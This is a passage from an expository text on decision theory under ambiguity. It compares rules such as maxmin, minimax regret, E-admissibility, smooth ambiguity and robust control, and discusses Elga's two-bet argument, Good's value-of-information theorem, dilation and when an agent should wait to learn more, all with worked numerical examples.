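Ellsberg suggested a different compromise, between the worst case and the agent's best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is 0.45, and the agent's degree of confidence in it is r. C is worth 55 under that estimate and 30 in the worst case, so it scores 55r + 30(1 − r), which exceeds 45 when r is above 0.6. Under this rule, an agent can become bolder by becoming more confident in its estimate, even if the estimate and the range stay the same.

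Another rule in this family uses weights that need not add up to 1. Suppose the agent gives S a weight of 0.2 and its negation a weight of 0.3, leaving 0.5 uncommitted, as a belief function might. David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility takes an act's lowest payoff and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the weight of getting it. For C, this is 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30, and for A it is 20. Maxmin gives the same scores, and the two rules always agree when the weights come from a belief function.

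Under minimax regret, a rule that goes back to Leonard Savage, the agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. For any probability p, an act's regret is the highest expected utility available minus the act's own expected utility. A's largest regret is 80 − 20 = 60, B's is 80 − 45 = 35 and C's is 70 − 30 = 40, so the agent chooses B.

Regret has the drawback of depending on which other acts are available. Suppose the agent can also choose act D, which wins 120 if S does not happen and loses 30 if it does. D has an expected utility of 90 when S has probability 0.2, which raises B's largest regret to 45. C's largest regret stays at 40, because it occurs at the other end of the range, where D is worth only 15. D's largest regret is 55. Adding D therefore makes the agent switch from B to C, even though it does not choose D.

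### Rules that only exclude acts

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, explains that a theory allowing Ellsberg's choices must give up either independence or completeness. Completeness is the axiom that, given any two acts, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Maxmin gives up independence. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley instead gave up completeness, so their rules may leave several acts permissible without treating them as equally good.

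Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an act if at least one probability in the credal set gives it the highest expected utility. A is best when the probability of S is 0.5 or more, and C is best when it is 0.5 or less. B is never best, because at every probability at least one of A and C has an expected utility of 50 or more. The rule therefore permits A and C but forbids B, the act that maxmin requires.

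Levi added two tests. Among the E-admissible acts, the agent should prefer those that best preserve its other E-admissible options. If several remain, it should choose the one with the highest minimum payoff. The second test does not separate A from C, because both have a minimum payoff of zero.

Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an act only if some single alternative is better under every probability in the set. A is better than B only when the probability of S is above 0.45, and C is better than B only when it is below 0.55. Neither is better than B throughout the range, so maximality permits B, as well as A and C.

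This exposes a weakness in maximality. Under every probability in the credal set, at least one of A and C is better than B, but neither is better under all of them. The coin toss between A and C is worth 50 under every probability, so if the agent can commit to it, maximality excludes B as well. Interval dominance, a still more permissive rule, excludes an act only if its highest expected utility is below another act's lowest. It permits all three acts, but it would exclude B if another option guaranteed an expected utility above 45.

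The main objection to these rules is that they often give little guidance. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, they permit both the popular choices and the opposite ones, so they do not explain why people prefer known odds.

### Averaging with a penalty for ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a probability over the possible probabilities but change how the agent averages. If μ(p) is the weight on p, the value of an act is

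V(act) = Σ μ(p) × φ(EU_p(act)),

where φ is an increasing function. A straight line gives the same choices as ordinary expected utility. A concave φ penalises acts whose expected utility varies with p, as a concave utility function penalises a spread of payoffs.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. The expected utility of C is then 80 or 30. If φ is the logarithm, C is worth as much as a certain utility of √(80 × 30) ≈ 49.0, so the agent chooses it over B. If φ(x) = −1/x, which is more strongly concave, C is worth only 2/(1/80 + 1/30) ≈ 43.6, so the agent chooses B. Only the attitude to ambiguity differs between the two cases. Klibanoff and colleagues consider this separation of beliefs from attitude a key feature of the model, because maxmin represents both with the credal set alone.

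Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from axioms about preferences between ordinary acts. The main axiom weakens Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they give the same result. They also study the special case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities.

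One objection is that an agent with precise weights on 0.2 and 0.7 also has a precise probability for S, 0.45, and could use that instead. Hill adds that the rule can require an agent to treat a 20% chance of a 50% chance of a prize differently from a 10% chance of the prize. That looks like a failure to multiply the two probabilities. In Halevy's experiment, most people who multiplied correctly were indifferent to ambiguity.

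Marinacci replies that the inner probability describes randomness in the world, while the outer one describes what the agent does not know about it, so the agent may reasonably have different attitudes to the two stages. This is convincing only if there is a real reason to care about the source of the uncertainty when the chances of each payoff are the same.

### What happens when the range narrows

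Now suppose new evidence narrows the agent's range for S from 0.2–0.7 to 0.4–0.48. The expected utility of A is then between 40 and 48, and that of C is between 52 and 60. Under maxmin, C scores 52 and B scores 45, so the agent gives up its sure payment and bets against S.

| Rule | Range 0.2 to 0.7 | Range 0.4 to 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | B | C |
| Minimax regret | B | C |
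| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case above 0.7 | B | C |
| Hurwicz, weight on the worst case below 0.7 | C | C |
| Smooth ambiguity, φ(x) = −1/x | B | C |
| Smooth ambiguity, logarithmic φ | C | C |
| E-admissibility | A or C | C |
| Maximality | A, B or C | C |
| Expected utility with one probability | C (at 0.45) | C (at any value) |

This is the clearest case of knowledge making an agent bolder. The evidence has moved the middle of the probability range for S only from 0.45 to 0.44, which raises the expected utility of C by 1 unit for a Bayesian who uses the midpoint. But it has raised the worst case for C by 22 units, and a maxmin agent ranks options by their worst case.

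The Bayesian makes no such shift because it never counted the spread of the range against C. The logarithmic agent and the more optimistic Hurwicz agent do count it, but not heavily enough to prefer B at the start. E-admissibility never allowed B, so the evidence only settles which bet to take. Under maximality, an agent that had chosen B must now switch to C, but one that had chosen C can keep it.

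Maxmin can recommend a bet even if the range is not very narrow. The agent prefers the sure 45 only if its range extends both below 0.45 and above 0.55. If the evidence rules out either the probabilities below 0.45 or those above 0.55, one of the bets has an expected utility of at least 45 throughout the range. The agent would need stronger evidence to turn down a larger sure payment, and if B paid 65, the agent would choose B with either range.

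When the range narrows, an agent that dislikes ambiguity becomes bolder, but some other agents become more cautious. An optimistic Hurwicz agent that gives no weight to the worst case would at first value C at 80 and prefer it to a sure 65. After the range narrows, C is worth at most 60, so the agent takes the sure payment. E-admissibility would at first permit all three acts and then only B.

### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

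Hill objects that in maxmin it is unclear whether a credal set represents what the agent believes or how cautious it is. If Ann is more averse to uncertainty than Bob but otherwise like him, maxmin represents this by giving her a larger set. An agent whose range narrows from 0.2–0.7 to 0.4–0.48 could therefore have learned something or become more tolerant of uncertainty. This matters in public decisions, where experts are supposed to supply the beliefs and policymakers the values.

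Maxmin also uses the same set of probabilities regardless of the stakes. Hill considers an urn when the agent knows only that it contains black and white balls. If the agent evaluates a billion-dollar bet on black using every probability from 0 to 1, maxmin requires it to do the same for a one-dollar bet, which seems too cautious.

Hill's alternative replaces the single credal set with nested sets. The larger the set, the less precise the opinions it represents and the more confidently the agent holds them. A separate function, the "cautiousness coefficient", assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. The agent then applies a rule such as maxmin or maximality to that set. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had earlier proposed using only sufficiently reliable probabilities, but they gave no formal account of how the required reliability depends on the decision.

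Hill's principle is to "choose boldly when one has sufficient confidence for the decision at hand". Suppose the agent is somewhat confident that the probability of S is between 0.4 and 0.48, and very confident that it is between 0.2 and 0.7. With payoffs of $45 and $100, it might use the narrow range and choose C. With payoffs of $45 million and $100 million, it might use the wide range and choose B. The example treats utility as proportional to money, to leave out ordinary risk aversion. Further evidence could make the agent confident enough in the narrow range to choose C at the higher stakes too.

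The change to the axioms is small. With standard credal sets, an agent must offer the same odds at any stakes. Hill requires only that an agent that accepts certain odds at high stakes also accepts them at low stakes. In Hill's example, an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A cautious agent might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket worth $1 million if the next ball is black, but well over 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is black.

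The rule separates beliefs from values more clearly, since the nested sets represent what the agent believes and the cautiousness coefficient represents its attitude. But someone still has to decide what counts as a single decision. If the agent faces the 100-dollar choice a million times, all on the same event S, and treats each as a small decision, it will end up with $100 million at stake on C, a bet it would have refused if offered all at once. To avoid this, the agent must judge the stakes of the whole series.

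### Elga's two bets

Series of choices also cause problems for rules that permit several acts. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. One loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The other wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows it will be offered both bets, one after the other. It cares only about money, values each dollar equally and learns nothing about H between the offers. If it accepts both bets, it gains $5 whether or not H is true.

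If H has probability p, the expected gain is 15 − 25p from the first bet and 25p − 10 from the second. An agent with a single probability accepts the first if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. If the agent's probability instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet's expected gain ranges from −5 to 12.5 and the second's from −7.5 to 10. E-admissibility and maximality then seem to permit the agent to refuse each bet and end up with nothing, when it could have had $5 for certain by accepting both.

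Elga takes it as a premise that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, and argues that every way of preventing this fails:

- **Using the midpoint of the range.** The agent would have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as falsely precise as having a probability of exactly 0.45.
- **Narrowing the range after each choice.** An agent that refused the first bet would have to become more confident in H, although its own choice is no evidence about the weather.
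- **Planning ahead.** An agent that refused the first bet would have to plan to accept the second. But the second bet has the same consequences whether or not the agent has turned down another one, so a previous refusal should not matter to an agent that cares only about money.
- **Judging whole sequences.** Refusing each bet would be rational but refusing both would not. This again makes the second choice depend on a past refusal that has no effect on its payoffs.

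Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits Sarah Moss with showing a further problem with the midpoint rule, which is that the midpoints may not form a consistent set of probabilities. If an agent knows only that a ball is red, blue or yellow, the probability of each colour ranges from 0 to 1, so each midpoint is 1/2 and the three add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

Elga also concedes in the errata that the argument does not work against maxmin if the agent looks ahead. He had originally listed maxmin among the rules that permit refusing both bets, and he credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out the calculation.

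| Choice on the first bet | Lowest expected gain if it accepts the second | Lowest expected gain if it refuses the second |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | −5 |
| Refused | −7.5 | 0 |

An agent that follows maxmin would reject either bet if it were offered alone. When the bets are offered in sequence, the agent will accept the second as a hedge if it has accepted the first, and refuse the second if it has refused the first. Before the first offer, it is therefore choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets.

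In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves more generally that a maxmin agent will take at least one of the bets if it knows its own beliefs, remembers its choices and is certain that it will choose rationally later, but that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit refusing both. Looking ahead does not help under these three rules because they do not settle what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse the second bet, whatever it does about the first. If H has probability 0.8, refusing the first bet is worth 5 on average and accepting it is worth 0, so E-admissibility permits refusal. It also permits refusing the second bet, because that bet has a negative expected gain if H has probability 0.1.

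Mahtani objects to the maxmin reply on other grounds. People with imprecise opinions often bet on a whim and might accept an offer they would have refused a few minutes earlier, just as someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets might easily have given the other answer. Such people cannot reliably predict their next bet, so they cannot reason backwards from it. A satisfactory theory must allow for this instability and still explain why nobody sensible refuses both of Elga's bets. Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence proposals are at least the right kind of answer.

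This is a strong objection to maxmin as a description of people with imprecise opinions. It is weaker against an agent that has adopted maxmin as a fixed policy, such as an investment fund with written rules, because that agent can work out what it will do next.

Defenders of the more permissive rules can instead reject Elga's premise. Levi accepted that an agent may use different probabilities in different choices and so turn down both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with credal sets can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that Elga's argument would show that no two goods are incomparable. For example, someone who cannot rank two careers might make a series of choices that are each permissible but leave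 them worse off than another series would have.

One can also accept Elga's premise and keep imprecise probabilities. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if having an imprecise probability is a case of vagueness. Susanna Rinard develops a similar idea, that it is indeterminate which probability in the credal set is the right one. On her view, an act is determinately irrational if it is irrational under every probability in the set. Refusing both bets meets this condition because it is irrational under any precise probability, even though it may be indeterminate which bet the agent should take.

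*Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, endorses Elga's argument as a reason to dismiss the claim that people have no impartial grounds for preferring one action to another. The argument is strongest against rules that let the agent choose freely at each step without constraining the whole series of choices, but the maxmin case shows that it does not refute credal sets in general.

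The agent can also avoid this problem by learning enough to narrow its range of probabilities. These rules permit refusing both bets only if the range includes a probability of at least 0.6 and another of at most 0.4. With a range of 0.2–0.7, the agent may refuse both. Narrowing the range to 0.4–0.48 again leads the agent to take a risk it might otherwise have declined, because it must now accept the first bet, which has an expected gain of at least $3.

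### When every model may be wrong

All these rules assume that the agent's set contains the right probability. If the agent's models are misspecified, meaning that none is correct, even the worst case in the set may be too optimistic. In Denti and Pomatto's special case, the agent believes that data can reveal the true probabilities, but an agent that doubts all its models can't be sure of that.

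The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent addressed this worry with a method from robust engineering. The agent starts with a model p but considers every alternative q, including ones it has no particular reason to believe. It charges each alternative a penalty that grows with its distance from p:

V(act) = minimum over q of [EU_q(act) + κ × Σ q(s) × ln(q(s)/p(s))],

where the sum runs over the possible states s. The number κ represents how far the agent trusts its model. A very large κ makes departures so costly that the agent simply maximises expected utility under p, while a small κ makes it focus on the worst outcome.

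Suppose the agent's model gives S a probability of 0.45 and κ is 100. The alternative that gives C its lowest score puts the probability of S at 0.69. C's expected utility is then 31.0, and adding the penalty of 11.7 gives a score of 42.7. The agent therefore chooses the sure 45, although C's expected utility under its own model is 55. If κ is 200, C's score rises to 48.8 and the agent chooses the bet.

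Hansen and Sargent's rule belongs to a broader family called variational preferences, which allows other penalties. Hill objects to the penalty, as to maxmin, because it mixes the agent's beliefs with its attitude to uncertainty. Hill also finds no argument that this is the rational way to choose, beyond its connection with robust methods in engineering and macroeconomics.

An agent can doubt that any of its models is correct and also be unsure which is best. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) formulates preferences for an agent with both concerns in settings that change randomly over time. For a single decision, a simple version is to rate each action by its lowest robust score across the models in the credal set.

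Under this version, narrowing the range does not always lead the agent to take the bet. With a range of 0.2–0.7, the agent chooses the sure payment, B, whether κ is 100 or 200. If the range narrows to 0.4–0.48 and κ is 200, the lowest score for the bet, C, is 45.8, so the agent switches to C. If κ is 100, the lowest score is only 39.9 and the agent stays with B. Even if this agent settled on exactly 0.44 as the best model, C would score 43.7, which is still too low. To choose C, it would need either evidence that lowered the probability of S below about 0.43 or a reason to trust its models more.

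## Can more information leave an agent worse off or more cautious?

An agent that ranks options by their worst case becomes bolder when new evidence narrows its range of probabilities. But evidence can also widen the range, and sometimes the agent knows in advance that this will happen whatever the evidence turns out to be. It may then be willing to pay to avoid seeing the evidence. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that an agent with a single probability function never has a reason to pay to avoid free information, as long as a few other conditions hold.

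### Good's theorem

Suppose a bet gains 3 units of utility if a marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. A fair coin decides which of two urns the marble comes from. One urn holds 8 black marbles and 2 white, and the other holds 2 black and 8 white. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, use urns like these to compare deciding whether to bet straight away with learning which urn it is before deciding.

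| | Mostly black urn | Mostly white urn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better option | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

An agent that doesn't know which urn it has must choose one row for both columns, and the better row averages 1. If it first learns which urn it has, it can choose the better row in each column, and these choices average 1.1.

The general proof works the same way. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned answer e, and let a* be the best act for an agent that learns nothing. For every answer e,

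max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e),

because a* is one of the acts available. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all the answers gives

Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e) ≥ Σ P(e) × EU(a* | e).

The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is the expected utility of acting now. They are equal only if a* would still be a best act after every possible answer.

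Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson proved this result before Good, in a 1931 paper, and that Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes also contain it.

The theorem concerns averages, so an agent can still be unlucky. If it learns that the marble comes from the mostly white urn, its expected utility falls from 1 to 0. The proof also depends on several conditions:

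- The information is free, which means that the agent has the same acts and the same utilities whether or not it looks.
- Exactly one answer from a known list will arrive, and the agent will know which.
- Neither looking nor acting changes the probabilities of the states.
- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule and then maximise expected utility.

Under these conditions, information can make the agent more cautious, as when the agent learns that the urn is mostly white and gives up the bet. But the agent cannot foresee that every answer will make it give up a bet it now prefers to take. The bet's current value is the average of its values after each possible answer, so if those were all negative, the current value would be negative too.

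Good's theorem compares learning something with learning nothing. In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as valuable as another to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever their prior probabilities and utilities. This holds exactly when adding random noise to the first experiment's results could reproduce those of the second. Suppose one test identifies which of two diseases a patient has with 90% accuracy, and another does so with 75% accuracy. Reversing the better test's result at random 18.75% of the time would make it exactly as accurate as the worse one, so nobody should prefer the worse one if both are free. Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked this way. One test might catch every case of a disease but give half of healthy people a false alarm, while another gives no false alarms but misses half of the cases. Which is better depends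 on how harmful each kind of error is. An experiment that reveals nothing is a noisy version of every other, so it ranks lowest, which is Good's result.

### When every answer makes the agent less sure

The theorem fails for some agents whose beliefs form a credal set. Suppose someone has tossed a coin that the agent knows is fair. The agent knows nothing about an unrelated claim Y, so its probability for Y ranges from 0 to 1. A reliable informant offers to tell the agent whether "the coin landed heads" and Y have the same truth value.

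Let y be the probability that one member of the credal set gives Y. For that member,

P(same) = ½ × y + ½ × (1 − y) = ½,

P(heads | same) = (½ × y) / ½ = y,

P(heads | different) = (½ × (1 − y)) / ½ = 1 − y.

Before the informant speaks, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, whichever answer the agent received, the members' probabilities for heads cover the whole range from 0 to 1, which is the most extreme form of dilation.

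Now offer the agent a bet that costs 40 and pays 100 if the coin landed heads, again in units of utility.

| | Before the answer | After "same" | After "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Expected gain from the bet | 10 | −40 to 60 | −40 to 60 |
| Choice under maxmin | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

More information makes an agent that follows maxmin expected utility more cautious in this case. The agent accepts the bet if it hasn't heard the answer but refuses it after hearing either answer. If it looks ahead, it sees that listening will leave it with nothing, whereas not listening is worth 10, so it would pay up to 10 to stop the informant from speaking.

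The problem arises because the informant's answer is incomplete. If the informant also revealed whether Y is true, the agent could work out how the coin had landed. It would then accept the bet only on heads, which has an expected value of ½ × 60 = 30 in advance. The agent would therefore pay more to get the complete answer than it would to avoid the incomplete one.

Oddly, every member of the credal set, taken alone, would be willing to listen. A member with y = 0.8 would accept the bet after "same", refuse it after "different" and expect to gain 20. A member with y = 0.5 would accept the bet after either answer and expect 10, as before. By Good's theorem, no member expects less than 10. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by treating the credal set as a committee. Each member would listen if it alone chose afterwards, but the whole committee will choose, and under its rule one pessimist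 can block the bet. Knowing this, all the members prefer not to listen. Good noted in 1974 that his argument doesn't cover decisions about whether someone else should learn more before choosing, which is the decision each committee member faces.

An optimistic agent can have the same problem. If the bet costs 60, its expected gain is −10 before the answer and ranges from −60 to 40 afterwards. An agent that follows Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.3 on the worst case would refuse the bet now. But after either answer, it would value the bet at 0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × 40 = 10 and accept it. This agent would pay up to 10 not to hear the answer, because it foresees that hearing it would make it too bold.

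### Should the probability of heads spread at all?

Roger White used a version of this puzzle in 2010 to argue against credal sets. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe it as a conflict between two principles that many philosophers accept. One requires an agent to match its probabilities to the chances it knows, so it should give heads a probability of 1/2. The other requires it to adopt the opinions it knows it will hold once it is better informed. This agent knows that its future self will have more evidence and no definite opinion about heads, so the second principle requires it to abandon its opinion now, even though it knows the coin is fair.

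James Joyce defends the spread. Once the agent has heard "same", a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on Y would, and the agent has no idea how likely Y is. On this view, the agent can therefore no longer say how likely heads is, though it could before.

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, show that dilation is less mysterious than it looks, because it requires the possibility of some dependence between the claim and the evidence. They measure dependence under a probability function p by

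p(E and F) / (p(E) × p(F)),

which is 1 if E and F are independent. The coin and Y are independent under every member of the credal set, but "heads" and "same" are not. For them the ratio is (y/2) / (1/4) = 2y, so some members think that hearing "same" favours heads and others think it favours tails. If two events are independent under every member, learning about one of them cannot dilate the other.

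Pedersen and Wheeler also argue that the agent may reasonably keep its probability for heads at 1/2 in this case. They point out that, with credal sets, one event can be irrelevant to the agent's estimate of another even though the two are not independent. They support this with a betting game in which the agent tosses a fair coin and an opponent tosses a coin whose bias the opponent has chosen. Whenever the coins match, the agent guesses which side came up, winning €1 if it is right and losing €1 if it is wrong. If it guesses at random, its expected profit is zero whatever the bias. If it guesses in any other way and the opponent knows this, the opponent can choose a bias that bankrupts it.

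However, the game supports only guessing at random at even stakes, not accepting a bet on heads. Suppose the opponent chooses a bias close to 0 and offers the bet on heads, which costs 40, only when the coins match. Nearly every match will then be two tails, and an agent that still gives heads 1/2 will lose 40 almost every time. The agent is safe only if it gets the same offer after mismatches too, in which case it gains 10 on average whatever the bias. An agent that has been told whether the coins match therefore has good reason to ask whether the offer depended on that.

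The agent also cannot keep heads at 1/2 by applying Bayes's rule to each member of a set that leaves Y open, because any single probability function that gives heads 1/2 after "same" and 1/2 after "different" must give Y exactly 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler present their model mainly to show that credal sets can accommodate both White's intuition and Joyce's, and less to give the correct account of the case.

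Giving up numerical probabilities does not remove the problem either. Eva and Stern consider an agent that makes only comparative judgements, such as "I am at least as confident in this as in that". They show from very weak norms for comparative confidence that such an agent can also know in advance that it will lose an opinion whatever it learns. In the coin case, the agent starts out equally confident in heads and tails and has no view on how Y compares with its negation. After it hears "same", comparing heads with tails amounts to comparing Y with its negation, so it no longer has a view on how heads compares with tails. Eva and Stern do not decide whether to give up one of the norms. But their result makes it hard to blame credal sets alone, since an agent seems to risk dilation whenever it is allowed to suspend judgement.

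### Rules that require refusal and rules that permit it

Dilation does no harm by itself. The agent loses 10 because of how it chooses afterwards, so another decision rule might do better.

Bradley and Steele use an argument from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld to show that the problem affects any rule that ranks all options but reverses a preference when the options are mixed with a third. Maxmin does this with the three acts from the previous section. The agent prefers the sure payment B to the bet A, but prefers A when a coin toss might give it the opposite bet, C, instead. Suppose the agent gets C on tails and its choice of A or B on heads. If it chooses after seeing heads, it takes B, and the arrangement scores 37.5 before the toss. If it has to choose before seeing the coin, it takes A, and the arrangement scores 50, so it would pay up to 12.5 not to see the coin before choosing.

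The same thing can happen when the agent knows every probability. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a gamble with two possible payoffs is worth the lower payoff plus r(p) times the difference between them, where p is the probability of the higher payoff. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². Suppose this agent gets 100 if a fair coin lands tails, and if it lands heads it can choose between a sure 65 and an 80% chance of 100. After seeing heads, it takes the sure 65, because the gamble is worth only 0.8² × 100 = 64. But before the toss, planning to take the gamble gives it a 90% chance of 100 overall, which is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81, while planning to take the sure amount is worth 65 + 0.5² × 35 = 73.75. The agent would therefore rather commit to the gamble before the toss than see the coin and then choose, because after seeing heads it would choose more cautiously than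 it now wants to.

Rules that leave some options unranked handle free information better. Bradley and Steele prove that an agent never has to refuse it under maximality, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. Whatever the agent learns, the act that is then best under a given probability in the set cannot be excluded, because no alternative is better under that probability. The agent might therefore choose that act every time. By Good's theorem, doing so is at least as good under that probability as not learning, so not learning cannot be better for certain. The result also holds for Levi's E-admissibility.

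For the bet that costs 40, the member that is sure Y is true values not listening at 10. It values listening at 10 if the committee would then accept the bet after either answer, 30 if only after "same", −20 if only after "different", and 0 if never. Since some of these values are higher than 10 and some are lower, the committee may listen or not.

Bradley and Steele conclude that rationality permits paying to avoid free evidence, and requires only that refusal never be the sole permissible choice. They think that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better. But their standard is weak, because the agent in the coin case may pay up to 30 not to listen, three times as much as a maxmin agent would. A tie-breaking rule can also make refusal mandatory again. Under Levi's final test, the agent chooses the permissible act with the highest minimum payoff, so it would refuse the bet after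 either answer. Since it can foresee this, it would be required not to listen.

Others take these results as an argument for a single probability function. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld asked whether a theory of rational choice should always forbid paying to avoid free data. The only theory they knew of that does is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1, and countably additive. Countable additivity means that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens.

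An agent whose prior is not countably additive may avoid information even if it has a precise probability for everything. Suppose someone picks two positive whole numbers independently, and the agent considers every number equally likely, so each has probability 0. By symmetry, the agent thinks the first number has a 1/2 probability of being larger. If it learns that the first number is 1,000, only 999 numbers are smaller, and their total probability is 0, so it becomes certain that the second number is larger. The same would happen whatever the first number was. If offered the 40-for-100 bet on the first number being larger, the agent would therefore pay up to 10 not to see that number.

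### An agent that doubts its own reasoning

Even a countably additive prior is not enough if the agent is unsure how it will respond to evidence. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof requires the agent both to update by Bayes's rule and to be certain that it will. Few agents should be certain of this, since strokes, drugs and ordinary biases can interfere with reasoning. An agent may also doubt that Bayes's rule is the right way to update.

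Neth gives the example of Ann, who maximises expected utility and assigns a single probability to each event. She can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and may watch the first toss before she chooses. She can make a small bet, which wins or loses 1, make a large bet, which wins 2 or loses 10, or decline both.

If Ann doesn't watch, she gives heads 1/2, and nothing on offer is worth more than 0. If she watches and updates correctly, she thinks the second toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the first. The small bet on a match is then worth 1/3, while the large one is worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 10 = −2. But Ann suspects that she might overreact and become, say, 95% sure of a match. The large bet would then seem to be worth 1.4 and the small one 0.9, so she would take the large one. (Neth uses 90%, but at that level the two bets are equally attractive.)

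If ε is the probability that she will overreact, watching is worth

(1 − ε) × ⅓ − ε × 2,

which is negative when ε is above 1/7. With a 10% chance of overreacting, watching is worth 0.1 and she should watch. With a 20% chance, it is worth about −0.13 and she should look away. Ann need not ever overreact for this to be the right decision. It is enough that she has good reason to think she might.

The maxmin agent avoids the informant because the answer would make it too cautious, whereas Ann avoids the toss because it might make her too bold. Neth suggests that the same fear can explain why people sometimes avoid free information. A teacher might grade papers without seeing the names to avoid giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks, and an investor might not check a portfolio every day to avoid reacting to small fluctuations.

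Neth proves that for an agent with any doubt about its updating, there is a possible choice in which free information has negative value. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best, which rules out lucky hunches, and that outcomes can have any utility within a certain range. Under the same assumption about errors, self-doubt never makes information more valuable.

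This does not mean that slightly fallible agents should often avoid information. If Ann thought she had only a 1% chance of overreacting, she should look away only if the large bet were worth less than −33. But the result weakens the argument for a single probability function. Critics of credal sets, such as Al-Najjar and Weinstein, object that ambiguity-averse agents may refuse free information, yet an expected-utility maximiser that recognises its own fallibility may refuse it too.

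### Is the rule or the situation at fault?

One way to tell whether the situation is responsible for a loss is to ask whether the agent would still lose if it could fix its plan before looking. Bradley and Steele imagine a friend offering to reveal the murderer to someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. No plan can restore the suspense. The information is not free in Good's sense, because it changes how much the reader will enjoy the book. Similarly, people may have good reason to refuse a genetic test if insurers could demand the result and raise their premiums. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would also refuse in these cases, so the refusals are due to the situation.

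Ann would lose nothing if she could commit in advance to making the small bet on whichever side comes up. The harm comes from how she might react to the information. She would overreact only by departing from Bayes's rule, so her decision rule is not at fault. She has to plan around her own fallibility, and a good way to do that is to write down the calculation before she looks or have a program make the choice.

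The maxmin agent would also lose nothing if it could commit itself to accepting the bet after either answer. This plan is worth 10 under every probability in the agent's set. No plan guarantees more, because the set includes a probability with y = 0.5, under which every plan is worth 10 or less. But unlike Ann, the agent needs protection from a future self that will follow its rule perfectly, so the fault lies in the rule, as it does with Buchak's rule and the optimistic version of Hurwicz's. In the case of the whole numbers, by contrast, the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and the fault is in the prior.

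A defender of maxmin can reply that the agent should apply the rule once, to whole plans, and then stick to the plan it chose. An investment fund with written rules could do this. But after hearing "same", the fund would have to accept a bet whose worst-case value is now −40. Another fund with the same rule and beliefs, but no earlier plan, would refuse it.

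## Should an agent that expects to learn more act now or hold back?

Good's theorem implies that an expected-utility maximiser that trusts its own updating never has a reason to avoid free information. It may even give up something valuable to learn more before it acts. Suppose it can build a project that will either gain 100 or lose 80 units of utility, with equal chances. It can never undo the project, and waiting one period cuts any payoff by a tenth.

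| | The agent will learn nothing | The agent will know the truth next period |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 45 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

If the agent will learn nothing, it should build now, because waiting shrinks the expected gain. If it will learn next period whether the project is good, it can wait and build only if it is, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45.

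The agent's present beliefs are the same whether or not it expects to learn more. The prospect of learning makes it cautious now, but half of the time it will learn that the project is good and then build without any risk.

More generally, if the project is good with probability p, building now is worth 180p − 80 and waiting to find out whether it is good is worth 90p. An agent that will learn nothing more should build if p is above 0.44. An agent that will soon know the truth should build now only if p is above 0.89. Expecting to learn the truth therefore raises how confident the agent must be that the project is good before building now.

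### The irreversibility effect

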